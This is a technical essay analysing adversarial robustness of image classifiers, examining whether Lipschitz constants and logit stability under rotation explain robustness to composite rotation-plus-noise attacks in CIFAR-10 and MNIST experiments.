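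The constant predicts robustness better when the training method stays the same. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to four of the robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks and to four trained on photographs of house numbers. In all eight cases, the constant and the robust accuracy moved in opposite directions. For TRADES with $\beta=6$ on CIFAR-10, the constant fell from 13.05 to 8.13 and robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. For adversarial training, the constant rose from 26.23 to 31.59 and robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference as small as the last one could be chance, but the overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance because it held in all eight cases.

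On the blog of their research group, UCSD ML, the researchers conclude that a very high Lipschitz constant means that a network is vulnerable, but that lowering the constant has diminishing returns and the lowest possible constant isn't the best one.

Part of the agreement in the table may also come from the measurements. Both the constant and the PGD accuracy come from ten steps of gradient search, so anything that makes the gradient useless makes the network look better than it is on both. For example, if a network first rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Neither search can then improve on its starting point, and the network looks both stable and robust. Yet the levels are only 0.067 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push most colour values onto a neighbouring level.

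The multi-targeted attack runs 20 steps towards each wrong class separately. Local linear regularization scored 7.5 points lower under this attack than under PGD, and the other robust networks scored 1.4 to 2.5 points lower. A reviewer who had called the ten-step attack inadequate accepted the evaluation after reading these results. The order of the networks is nearly the same under both attacks, so a weak attack doesn't explain the exceptions.

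### Why networks with equal constants can differ

The missing margin is the most likely explanation. If each logit moves by at most $L$ times the largest pixel change, the label is safe as long as

$$\epsilon<\frac{m(x)}{2L}$$

With $L=20$, a picture with a margin of 3 is safe up to 0.075, well beyond the usual budget, but one with a margin of 0.5 is safe only up to 0.0125. Yang and colleagues don't report margins, so readers can't check whether small margins explain the poor result of gradient regularization.

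The constant also counts changes in the logits that help. An attack that could only raise the correct class's logit would increase the constant without endangering any prediction. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes a way to penalize the Lipschitz constant only along directions that make the network vulnerable. The method still relies on global constants, which its authors acknowledge can be conservative.

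Researchers usually have only an upper bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant, and the simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers. Huster and colleagues show that this bound can exceed the true constant, using the function $|x|$, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A network can compute it as $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the second, which adds two numbers, has a constant of 2, so the product is 2. They proved that no network of this type can compute $|x|$ with a smaller product. For functions that go up and down many times, the bound can grow without limit while the true constant stays at 1.

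A penalty on the product therefore discourages bends in the function, even harmless ones. Huster and colleagues saw this effect in a two-layer MNIST network. A moderate penalty increased the perturbation size for which they could guarantee the label, but a heavier one reduced accuracy on unmodified digits and eventually stopped improving the guarantee. The same happened on the training digits, so the network was underfitting.

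A loose bound can still rank networks correctly if it is loose by a similar factor for all of them. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks that sort MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The researchers varied the rank of the layers, which changes how strongly a layer concentrates its effect in a few directions, and compared their bound with the increase in loss under attack. The bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the actual increase was 0.947. They also measured how far an attack moved the network's internal features relative to the size of the perturbation, using 1,000 test digits. Both the average and the maximum of this ratio increased with the global bound.

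This is the best evidence for the constant as a predictor, though the conditions were favourable. All the networks had the same design and differed in only one setting. The outcome measured was the loss, which, unlike robust accuracy, depends on the scale of the logits, as the constant does. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, where the training methods differed and the outcome was accuracy, the constant was a much worse predictor.

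### Several networks voting together

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity*, trained groups of three networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures together and capped the Lipschitz constant of each layer. Lowering the cap made each network more robust by itself, but it also made an adversarial picture that fooled one network more likely to fool the others, which defeats much of the purpose of using several.

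They explain this with an inequality. If the loss of each network has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of size $\epsilon$ changes it by at most $L\epsilon$. Two networks with equal losses on the original image therefore have losses that differ by at most $2L\epsilon$ on the attacked one, and a smaller $L$ tightens this limit. The inequality would also hold if both networks resisted the attack, so it doesn't prove that attacks transfer. The evidence for that is the measured transfer rates.

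The researchers attacked groups of capped networks with pictures made to fool separately trained networks. Robust accuracy was 26.2% for one capped network, 26.4% for three and 27.5% for nine. The researchers then added a training penalty that makes corresponding layers in different networks sensitive to different directions. Accuracy rose to 32.2% with three networks and 45.1% with nine, although the cap on each layer was the same. The Lipschitz constants of a group's members therefore leave out an important factor in the group's robustness, which is whether the members fail on the same pictures.

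### Training for a small constant

If a small Lipschitz constant caused robustness, training a classifier to have one should make it robust. In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (2026), Khalid and Paaßen split the classifier into an embedding network, which turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and a simple classifier that works on that list. They proved that if the simple classifier tolerates changes up to $\epsilon$ and the embedding has constant $L$, the full classifier tolerates changes up to $\epsilon/L$ in the picture. Halving $L$ doubles this distance only if $\epsilon$ stays the same. A smaller $L$ also squeezes the embedded pictures closer together, which reduces $\epsilon$, so the ratio may hardly change.

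The longer follow-up study, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, has mixed results. Its training method adds random noise to each picture and penalizes the network if the embedding moves more than 0.032 times as far as the picture did. The simple classifier was either linear or compared the embedding with one typical example per class. On MNIST, the version with typical examples kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, an attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation needed an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.194 to fool this version, with or without the penalty. Whether the linear classifiers gained on CIFAR-10 is unclear, because the results section reports a clear gain at small budgets and the discussion reports none.

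One reason for the weak result on CIFAR-10 is that the training didn't reach its target. The embedding exceeded the limit on 95% of the sampled pairs, and moved on average 0.081 times as far as the picture. A stronger penalty lowers this ratio but also makes the network less accurate. On Imagenette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, increasing the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 reduced the average ratio from 0.103 to 0.023 and the accuracy on untouched pictures from 76% to 31%, as the network came much closer to giving every picture the same output.

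Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attacker. If a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values, with weights of equal size, and each value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel. An attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up, which moves the score $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times as far as random noise typically does. A network can therefore be very stable under random noise and still fail under PGD.

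Other researchers build the limit into the layers, so that the whole network's constant can't exceed 1 however it is trained. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they improved certified robust accuracy, the share of pictures with a proven correct label, by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy (*LiST*, 2026), and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between guarantees and measured robustness has narrowed over the past decade. Two networks with the same limit of 1 can still have very different certified accuracy, and that difference comes entirely from their margins.

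### Invariance and natural changes in the pictures

Stability does seem to predict accuracy on new kinds of pictures when nobody is attacking. Deng, Gould and Zheng tested this in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022). Their measure, effective invariance, reflects both whether a network's prediction stays the same when a picture is transformed and how confident the network is. They compared many networks on eight test sets, including the standard ImageNet test pictures and a set showing the same kinds of object in different artistic styles. Networks with higher effective invariance were also more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. More training data seemed to improve invariance and accuracy more than adding altered copies of existing pictures did.

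This is a correlation between two averages, which may have a common cause. A network that has learned better features will probably be more accurate, more confident and less easily disturbed by a transformation. Nobody in this setting searches for the most damaging change. A style shift is large, but it isn't chosen to exploit a particular network's weaknesses the way the tiny changes in a pixel attack are.

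Of Yang and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 networks, the ordinary one was the most accurate on untouched pictures, at 93.81%, but got none right under attack. The most robust network reached only 84.46% on untouched pictures. If effective invariance followed accuracy among these networks as it did in the ImageNet tests, the least robust one would score highest on it.

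## What did the experiment on logit stability and composite attacks find?

Rowe and colleagues compared eleven CIFAR-10 networks that shared one design, a 34-layer wide residual network, but differed in the attacks used to train them. One network, trained on a mixture of attacks, was far more robust to composite attacks than the rest. Its logits also changed little when the researchers rotated and shifted its input, and they suggested that this stability helps explain its robustness. The difference in robustness is clear in their results, but the explanation is much less certain, and the best evidence for doubting it is in their own table.

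### How they trained the networks

One network had ordinary training on untouched pictures. The other ten used TRADES, with five versions of its penalty on how far the output moves, each at $\beta=3$ and $\beta=6$:

- **Pixel:** PGD searches for the noise that moves the output most.
- **RT:** the training program draws ten random transformations and keeps the worst.
- **Union:** the program runs both of these searches and trains on whichever result moves the output more. This is the "max" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh.
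- **Composite:** the program keeps the worst of ten random transformations, then runs PGD on that transformed picture.
- **TRADES-All:** for each picture, the program picks a pixel, RT or composite example at random, with equal probability.

Rowe and colleagues designed TRADES-All because a network that trains on only one type of example may not strike a good balance between the different attacks. Averaged over the random choice, its training objective is

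$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{\beta}{3}\sum_{A}\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

where $A$ runs over the pixel, RT and composite sets. Tramèr and Boneh had already tried an "avg" strategy, which trains on an example from every attack for each picture. TRADES-All adds composite examples to that idea and saves time by using one example per picture. It needs PGD for only two thirds of the pictures, so training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 35 for pixel training, 47 for composite training and 50 for union training.

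The researchers used the same random seed for every network except the pixel network with $\beta=6$, which Zhang and colleagues had already trained and published. The shared seed gave the other networks the same starting weights and the same order of training pictures. This makes the comparison fairer, but each figure still comes from a single training run, and another seed would have given somewhat different figures.

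*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports that ten TRADES networks of a similar design had an average robust accuracy of 54.44% against pixel attacks, with a spread of 0.39 points. If that spread is a standard deviation and also applies to the 2022 experiment, two runs of the same method would often differ by half a point and only rarely by more than about 1.1. The spread in the 2022 experiment may be larger, because the ten networks used weights averaged during training, which probably makes results steadier. It may also be larger for composite accuracy than for pixel accuracy.

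### How they attacked them

Rowe and colleagues used both PGD and a stronger method, Adaptive Auto Attack (AAA), for the pixel attack at test time. Liu, Cheng and colleagues based AAA on two observations about where attacks waste effort (*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, 2022).

An earlier attack gives each logit a random weight between −1 and 1, changes the picture to move the weighted sum of the logits, and starts its search from there. When Liu and colleagues ran this attack on eleven defended networks, they found that the successful weights were unevenly spread. On some networks, for example, they tended to be negative for the true class and positive for the class the network ended up predicting. AAA therefore records the successful weights in its first round and uses their signs to choose starting points in later rounds.

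Some pictures are also much harder to attack than others, so AAA ranks the pictures by how close they are to a wrong prediction, stops attacking the hardest ones, and uses the saved steps on the rest. On nearly 50 defended networks, it always found a lower robust accuracy than the existing methods, using about a tenth as many steps on average.

The choice of attack also affects the 2022 results. On CIFAR-10, the best network had a composite accuracy of 40.24% under 20 steps of PGD and 35.33% under AAA. The pixel, union and composite accuracies below are from AAA unless stated otherwise.

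The RT attack was the grid search over 300 transformations, and the composite attack ran AAA on only the worst one. Tramèr and Boneh were more thorough: they ran the noise attack on every transformation they sampled and kept the worst result. Attacking only the worst transformation may favour the composite and TRADES-All networks, because both trained on examples made the same way, with the transformation chosen before the noise. An attacker who chose the transformation and noise together might find weaknesses that this training didn't cover.

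The way an attacker combines changes can considerably affect how often the attack succeeds. When Hsiung and colleagues let their attack learn the best order for its changes instead of using a random order, its success rate rose by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

### Accuracy under each attack

These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, from the highest composite accuracy to the lowest:

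| Training | $\beta$ | Untouched | RT | Pixel | Union | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-All | 6 | 83.65 | 76.01 | 49.45 | 49.17 | 35.33 |
| TRADES-All | 3 | 85.49 | 77.87 | 48.53 | 48.28 | 33.31 |
| Composite | 3 | 83.81 | 73.63 | 40.32 | 40.02 | 25.79 |
| Composite | 6 | 82.77 | 68.01 | 39.84 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| Union | 6 | 84.72 | 77.39 | 50.66 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| Union | 3 | 86.42 | 76.14 | 47.91 | 46.46 | 7.01 |
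| Pixel | 6 | 84.92 | 18.51 | 53.01 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Pixel | 3 | 86.36 | 15.50 | 51.20 | 9.53 | 2.51 |
| RT | 3 | 95.46 | 82.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RT | 6 | 94.91 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | – | 93.68 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TRADES-All has the highest composite accuracy at both values of $\beta$. It even outperforms the networks trained only on composite examples, by 7.5 points at $\beta=3$ and 15.9 at $\beta=6$. Rowe and colleagues conclude that alternating between attacks during training can help. Training only on composite examples may have been too hard, since every penalty came from a picture that was both transformed and noisy. It also included few, if any, upright pictures with noise, which probably explains why the composite networks' pixel accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of the other networks trained against noise.

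Surprisingly, union training at $\beta=6$ gives the highest accuracy against the union attacker, which tries the two attacks separately, but does poorly against the composite attacker, which applies them together (49.86% versus 14.25%). The network's union accuracy is 98% of its pixel accuracy, so nearly every picture it classified correctly under the pixel attack was also classified correctly under the RT attack. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed the same pattern in their own networks, which mostly resisted either every attack on a picture or none.

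A division shows where the accuracy goes. Pixel accuracy divided by accuracy on untouched pictures gives the share of correctly classified pictures that survive noise when they are upright. Composite accuracy divided by RT accuracy gives roughly the same share for pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the worst transformation. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share that noise fools, here for $\beta=6$:

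| Training | Fooled by noise when upright | Fooled by noise after the worst transformation |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES-All | 41% | 54% |
| Composite | 52% | 71% |
| Union | 40% | 82% |
| Pixel | 38% | 81% |

The union network resists noise as well as TRADES-All does on upright pictures. On transformed pictures, it resists noise no better than a network trained without rotations, although it classifies far more of those pictures correctly when no noise is added.

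The MNIST results mostly agree. Rowe and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST, with a much larger noise budget of 0.3, and tested $\beta=1$ as well as 3 and 6. TRADES-All with $\beta=6$ again had the highest composite accuracy, 61.74%, compared with 58.21% for composite training and 44.52% for union training. All three had union accuracies between 88% and 92%, at least 28 points higher than their composite accuracies. The pixel, RT and ordinary networks had composite accuracies of at most 0.04%.

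On MNIST, composite training beat TRADES-All by 55.61% to 49.47% at $\beta=1$ and narrowly at $\beta=3$, so the benefit of alternating attacks isn't as consistent as it looks on CIFAR-10. The best network's composite accuracy was almost 14 points lower under AAA, the stronger attack, than under PGD (61.74% against 75.38%), while its pixel accuracies under the two attacks differed by only 3 points. An even stronger attack might therefore lower the composite accuracy further.

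RT accuracies also vary widely between studies. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 25.94% here, while Tramèr and Boneh measured 5.9% for theirs and Engstrom and colleagues 2.80%. The 2022 study's coarser grid probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because ten random transformations were enough to reduce Engstrom and colleagues' network to 20.13%. On MNIST, accuracy is lower here, at 0.19% compared with 26.02% in the earlier study. Network design, or how the software fills the empty corners of a rotated picture, may matter more than the grid.

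### What the stability plots show

To find out why TRADES-All did so well, Rowe and colleagues plotted the median logit change against transformation strength (degrees plus pixels), with and without added noise.

Without noise, the outputs of the ordinary and RT networks hardly change until the strength reaches about 20. The TRADES-All network has a median of about 0.02 at every strength, which is close to theirs and lower than that of any other network trained against noise. With noise added, the ordinary and RT networks become very unstable, and TRADES-All is the most stable.

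They conclude that a network needs strong stability under RT transformations to resist composite attacks, but that too much of this stability may reduce accuracy under pixel attacks. They base the second conclusion on the ordinary and RT networks, which are very stable under transformations but have zero accuracy under pixel attacks. In their view, TRADES-All balances the two kinds of stability, because its RT examples encourage stability under rotation and its pixel and composite examples encourage stability under noise.

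Comparing logit changes between these networks is risky because their logits differ in scale. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, with three seeds for each. The adversarially trained networks had much lower top logits and much smaller margins, with many margins close to zero and few above 5. A logit change of 0.5 could therefore overturn many predictions in an adversarially trained network but hardly any in an ordinary one.

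The ordinary network's flat curve is another reason to suspect that the plots show softmax probabilities. If its logits are large, rotating a typical image by 15 degrees should change them noticeably. If the plots do show probabilities, part of the apparent stability of the ordinary and RT networks comes from their high confidence.

Seguin and colleagues also found that pictures with large margins were much more likely to survive an attack in adversarially trained networks, but not in ordinary ones. For the eight networks trained against noise, a plot of the margins left after each transformation would probably have been more informative than the logit change alone.

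### Is stability needed against composite attacks?

Part of the first conclusion is true by definition. A composite attacker can rotate a picture without adding noise, so a network that fails on rotated pictures must also fail against the composite attacker. Robustness to this attacker therefore requires the predicted label to stay the same under rotation, but the logits may still change a lot, for instance if the rotation makes the network more confident in the right answer.

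Stability alone does not make a network robust to composite attacks, as Rowe and colleagues point out. The RT networks are among the most stable under transformations and keep about 82% accuracy under the RT attack, yet the composite attack fools them on every picture.

The median is misleading for the ordinary network, which looks nearly as stable as the RT networks but has only 25.94% accuracy under the grid search. The ordinary network is also nearly invariant only to transformations with a strength of 20 or less. If the 12 angles are evenly spaced from −30 to 30 degrees, 148 of the 300 transformations are stronger than that, and the attacker can choose any of them.

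A fairer test would compare networks that resist each attack separately about equally well, as the union and TRADES-All networks at $\beta=6$ nearly do. The union network has an RT accuracy of 77.39% and a pixel accuracy of 50.66%, compared with 76.01% and 49.45% for TRADES-All. These differences are little more than a change of seed might produce. Under the composite attack, however, the union network's accuracy is 14.25%, while TRADES-All's is 35.33%.

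The same comparison is possible at every other value of $\beta$:

| Data | $\beta$ | RT: union / All | Pixel: union / All | Composite: union / All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 76.14 / 77.87 | 47.91 / 48.53 | 7.01 / 33.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 77.39 / 76.01 | 50.66 / 49.45 | 14.25 / 35.33 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.08 / 93.93 | 91.32 / 92.54 | 21.97 / 49.47 |
| MNIST | 3 | 95.00 / 94.05 | 92.21 / 92.33 | 39.72 / 58.68 |
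| MNIST | 6 | 94.99 / 93.60 | 92.49 / 92.19 | 44.52 / 61.74 |

In all five pairs, the accuracies under the separate attacks are within 2 points of each other, but TRADES-All is 17 to 28 points ahead under the composite attack. Differences this large and consistent are very unlikely to come from the choice of seed. The obvious explanation is that TRADES-All trained on composite examples and the union networks did not.

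The rank correlation between RT accuracy and composite accuracy points the same way. It comes out as follows for the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Networks compared | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | −0.03 |
| Those that trained against noise | 8 | 0.57 |
| Those that trained against both noise and transformations | 6 | −0.03 |

Over all eleven networks, there is no relationship between RT accuracy and composite accuracy, largely because the RT networks have the highest RT accuracy and a composite accuracy of zero. Leaving out the three networks that never trained against noise raises the correlation to 0.57, but with only eight networks, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance more than one time in ten. It also falls to about zero without the two pixel networks, which rank last on both measures. On MNIST, the correlation is −0.63 for the nine networks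 that trained against both noise and transformations, so the networks that resisted transformations better tended to resist composite attacks worse.

RT accuracy therefore separates networks that never learned to handle rotation from those that did, but it doesn't predict which of the latter will withstand a composite attack. Accuracy against the union attacker has a similar limitation. Its rank correlation with composite accuracy is 0.86 over all eleven CIFAR-10 networks but only 0.14 over the six.

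RT accuracy is only a proxy for logit stability, though. It counts correct labels after the worst transformation, and two networks with the same count can differ in how far their logits move. In the plots, the logits of TRADES-All moved less than those of the union networks, so logit stability may capture a difference that RT accuracy misses. That would support a weaker version of the first conclusion, that stable logits are a useful sign of robustness to composite attacks among networks that already resist both attacks separately. But training on composite examples could produce both the stable logits and the robustness, so making the logits more stable by other means might not help.

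### Does stability reduce pixel accuracy?

The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. The ordinary and RT networks have RT accuracies of 26% and 82%, but both have a pixel accuracy of zero. Neither was trained against noise, and a network without that training will normally fail a pixel attack however stable it is under rotation. Because pixel accuracy was already zero, any harm from stability under transformations could not be detected here.

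A better comparison is between the pixel networks and networks also trained against transformations. At $\beta=6$, pixel accuracy falls from 53.01% to 50.66% with union training and to 49.45% with TRADES-All, losses of 2.4 and 3.6 points. At $\beta=3$, where Rowe and colleagues trained every network themselves, the losses are 3.3 and 2.7 points. These losses are small but probably real, since they are larger than the usual difference between seeds.

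They may still have nothing to do with stability. In TRADES-All, only a third of the penalties come from noise on an upright picture, which is what the pixel attack uses. In union training, the share depends on how often the noise moves the output more than the rotation does. Either way, the network trains less on pixel attacks than a pixel network does, and that alone could lower its pixel accuracy by a few points. The network also has to use some of its capacity to recognise rotated pictures, which could reduce its pixel accuracy even if its logits were no more stable.

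Among the six networks trained against both noise and transformations, those with higher RT accuracy tended to have higher pixel accuracy too, with a rank correlation of 0.71. If stability were harmful, one would expect the opposite. Much of the correlation comes from the two composite networks, which did badly on both measures, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together. But the table shows no sign that greater RT robustness lowered these networks' pixel accuracy.

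### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment provides only a handful of independent comparisons, because it used eleven networks of one design, five types of TRADES training and one seed. Rowe and colleagues also looked at stability only after they knew which network was most robust. TRADES-All differs from the others in several ways, any of which could have seemed like the explanation. A more convincing test would be to use stability to predict how new networks will rank before attacking them.

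The PGD search in the noisy version of the stability plots runs for only ten steps, half as many as in the main CIFAR-10 comparison. Small logit changes in that version may mean that the network is stable, or that ten steps weren't enough to find noise that would change the logits more. The plots also cover only one batch of 128 pictures. On the whole test set, the stronger composite attack reduces even the most robust network to 35% accuracy, so it succeeds on about two thirds of the pictures, including the median one.

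Above all, the researchers never varied stability by itself. They could have done so by changing only the weight of the RT examples in TRADES-All and keeping the pixel and composite examples fixed. If composite accuracy had risen and fallen with stability, the first conclusion would have much better support. Even training one network that alternated between pixel and composite examples, without RT examples, would have shown whether the RT examples contribute anything.

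Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, changed invariance directly, though they used image corruptions and no attacker. There were six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, speckled noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. They trained networks on pictures with one corruption or none, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six. Some networks had an extra training term that pulls together a network's internal features for differently corrupted copies of the same picture and pushes apart the features of different pictures.

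On handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces, this extra term improved accuracy on the combinations only slightly. Mason and colleagues also scored how similarly each network's internal features responded to the single corruptions, but this score did not correlate with accuracy on the combinations. A network with a separate module to undo each corruption did consistently better, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers applied the modules that matched the corruptions in each test picture.

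Their invariance concerns the features just before the logits, and a 90-degree turn is much larger than any rotation an RT attacker may use, so the results don't apply directly to composite attacks. But they make it less plausible that a network invariant to each change separately will also cope with the changes combined. The union networks of the 2022 experiment had the same problem under attack.

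## Why can a classifier that is stable under rotation fail against a composite attack?

A composite attack changes the logits twice, first by rotating the image and then by adding noise to the rotated image. Stability under rotation limits only the first change. The second can still be large even if the classifier resists noise on the upright image, because the noise is added to a different image. Exact invariance would make that resistance carry over to the rotated image, but only under conditions that trained networks and real rotations don't meet.

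### Splitting the logit change

Write $T(x)$ for the transformed picture and $\delta$ for the noise, which changes each colour value by at most $\epsilon$. Adding and subtracting $f(T(x))$ splits the total change in the logits into two terms:

$$f(T(x)+\delta)-f(x)=\underbrace{f(T(x))-f(x)}_{\text{transformation term}}+\underbrace{f(T(x)+\delta)-f(T(x))}_{\text{noise term}}$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. With $a$ for the length of the transformation term and $b$ for the length of the noise term,

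$$|b-a|\ \le\ \|f(T(x)+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\ \le\ a+b$$

When logits are stable under transformations, $a$ is small, so the total change is almost equal to $b$. The stability measurement gives no information about $b$.

The cat photograph has a margin of 1.8, so its label stays the same under any logit change shorter than 1.27. If a rotation moves the logits by only 0.2, the noise still has to move them by at least 1.07 to change the label. A pixel attack can usually do this easily if the network was never trained against noise.

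Pixel robustness at $x$ limits $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$, but a composite attack adds noise to the rotated image, so its noise term is $f(T(x)+\delta)-f(T(x))$. For almost any visible rotation, $T(x)$ lies far outside the pixel ball around $x$, and the logits can change much more in the ball around $T(x)$ than in the ball around $x$. A global Lipschitz constant would limit the change in both balls, but the bounds researchers can compute are usually too loose to help.

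This would explain why union training did so badly against the composite attack in the 2022 experiment. Its penalty covers the logit changes from $x$ to $T(x)$ and from $x$ to $x+\delta$, but does not directly constrain the noise term at $T(x)$.

The stability plots of Rowe and colleagues show the transformation term in the version without noise and the total in the version with noise. For the ordinary and RT networks, nearly all the movement at moderate strengths comes from the noise. The noise's share is harder to tell for the other networks, since subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median of the difference. Plotting the noise term by itself would have taken very little extra work, because Rowe and colleagues already had to compute $T(x)$ before adding noise to it.

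Robustness to pixel attacks on clean pictures can also fail to carry over to pictures altered in ways other than rotation. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built networks from equivariant layers, whose internal features change in a predictable way when the input is transformed. Among five designs, the one that combined rotation- and scale-equivariant layers with ordinary ones in parallel was the most robust to pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers also attacked pictures already altered by fog, blur and 17 other corruptions, using several noise budgets. At a budget of 0.01, this design averaged 2.95% accuracy, while a standard network averaged 7.28%. Part of the difference may come from the corruptions themselves, since the comparison doesn't include accuracy on corrupted pictures without attack noise, but the ranking from the clean pictures didn't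 hold.

### Flat along a surface, steep away from it

An RT attacker controls three numbers, so the transformed copies of one picture form a surface of at most three dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. At a typical point, three directions run along the surface and 3,069 are at right angles to it. If the logits are constant over the surface, their slope is zero along those three directions but can take any value along the other 3,069.

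A pixel attack changes an image almost entirely in directions that lead off the surface of transformed images. Where black borders white, interpolation means that a shift of 0.031 pixels changes the border pixel by 0.031 of the full range, which is already the attack's limit for each pixel. Any movement along the surface within that limit is therefore too small to see, while noise in other directions can change every pixel by the full 0.031.

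A made-up margin shows how both kinds of robustness can hold separately and fail together. Let $u$ be the amount of noise in the most harmful direction, and let the margin at angle $\theta$ be

$$m(\theta,u)=1-k(\theta)\,u$$

where the slope $k$ is 10 for the upright picture and rises smoothly to 50 at 30 degrees. Without noise, the margin is exactly 1 at every angle, which is perfect stability under rotation. At the full budget of 0.031, the margin of the upright picture is 0.69, so the label survives. At 30 degrees it is −0.55, and the label changes.

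Wang and colleagues describe the same geometry for equivariant networks. They split a perturbation into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, and state that the gradient varies much more in response to the second part. This is too strong as a theorem, because a function that gives every picture the same logits is equivariant and has zero gradient everywhere, so neither part changes the gradient. The statement is better read as a warning that built-in symmetry leaves a network exposed to perturbations unrelated to the symmetry.

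A proof by Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, shows how narrow the effect of an invariance penalty can be. They considered a linear network $f(x)=Wx$ and trained it only to give $x$ and one transformed copy $Gx$ the same output. In the limit of very small training steps, the weights after time $t$ are

$$W(t)=W(0)\exp\big(-t\,(x-Gx)(x-Gx)^\top\big)$$

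The matrix in the exponent has rank one, so training removes the network's response to changes in the direction $x-Gx$ but does not affect its response to changes in any perpendicular direction.

In Moskalev and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks, the invariance penalty also made the networks considerably less sensitive to input changes in general, as measured by the largest factor by which a network can amplify a small change. They suggest that these networks become invariant to a rotation partly by reacting less to all input changes, which would reduce the noise term too. But accuracy on rotated digits also fell, from 94.0% to 87.9%, and the researchers didn't compare the lower sensitivity with the margins, which may have shrunk along with it. The RT networks of the 2022 study were trained with a similar penalty and still had zero accuracy under pixel attacks, so any general loss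 of sensitivity was far too small to protect them.

### When invariance would be enough

Stability on the surface leaves the slopes away from it free because it compares only $x$ with $T(x)$. A classifier that treats every input and its transformed copy alike, noisy inputs included, is much more constrained. Suppose that:

1. $f(Tz)=f(z)$ for every input $z$.
2. $T$ is linear and invertible, so that an inverse $T^{-1}$ undoes it exactly.
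3. $T$ preserves the pixel budget, meaning that $\|T\delta\|_\infty=\|\delta\|_\infty$ for all $\delta$.

Linearity means that transforming a sum of two pictures gives the sum of the transformed pictures. Moving pixels around has this property, and so does blending neighbouring values. The noise can then be pulled inside the transformation:

$$f(Tx+\delta)=f\big(T(x+T^{-1}\delta)\big)=f(x+T^{-1}\delta)$$

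The first equality holds because $T$ is linear and invertible. The second follows from invariance at the input $x+T^{-1}\delta$, a noisy upright picture. Because $T$ preserves the budget, $T^{-1}\delta$ is permitted noise whenever $\delta$ is, and every permitted noise pattern can be written as $T^{-1}\delta$ for some permitted $\delta$. The worst noise on the rotated picture is therefore exactly as harmful as the worst noise on the upright one. If this holds for all the transformations an attacker may use, composite robust accuracy equals pixel robust accuracy.

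Kamath and colleagues, whose main result is a theorem on the conflict between the two kinds of robustness, make essentially this point when they set up their problem. They note that if a classifier is exactly invariant, the largest share of its predictions that a pixel attack can change is the same on transformed data as on the original data. They call the case of a classifier that is invariant on most but not all inputs "a bit more subtle".

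A more general version covers outputs that should rotate with the input, such as the predicted path of an object in drone footage. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) proved in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that an equivariant model withstands noise combined with a transformation if and only if it withstands the noise alone. In their definition, the attacker adds the noise before transforming the input, while the composite attack transforms first. The two orders give the same set of pictures only if the transformation preserves distances, which they assume for their main results.

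An exactly invariant classifier that fails every pixel attack also fails every composite one, so the zeros in both columns for the RT networks are not evidence against their invariance. At $\beta=6$, the union network's composite accuracy is 36 points below its pixel accuracy, so at least one of the three conditions must fail for it. The gap is only 14 points for TRADES-All, which was tested on the same rotated and cropped pictures, so defects in the transformations themselves probably don't account for most of the union network's gap.

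### Invariance on the data and invariance everywhere

Measuring stability on test pictures can't establish the first condition, because the proof uses invariance at $x+T^{-1}\delta$, a picture an attacker has altered. The rate of invariance, shift consistency and the noise-free plots of the 2022 study all start from unaltered pictures.

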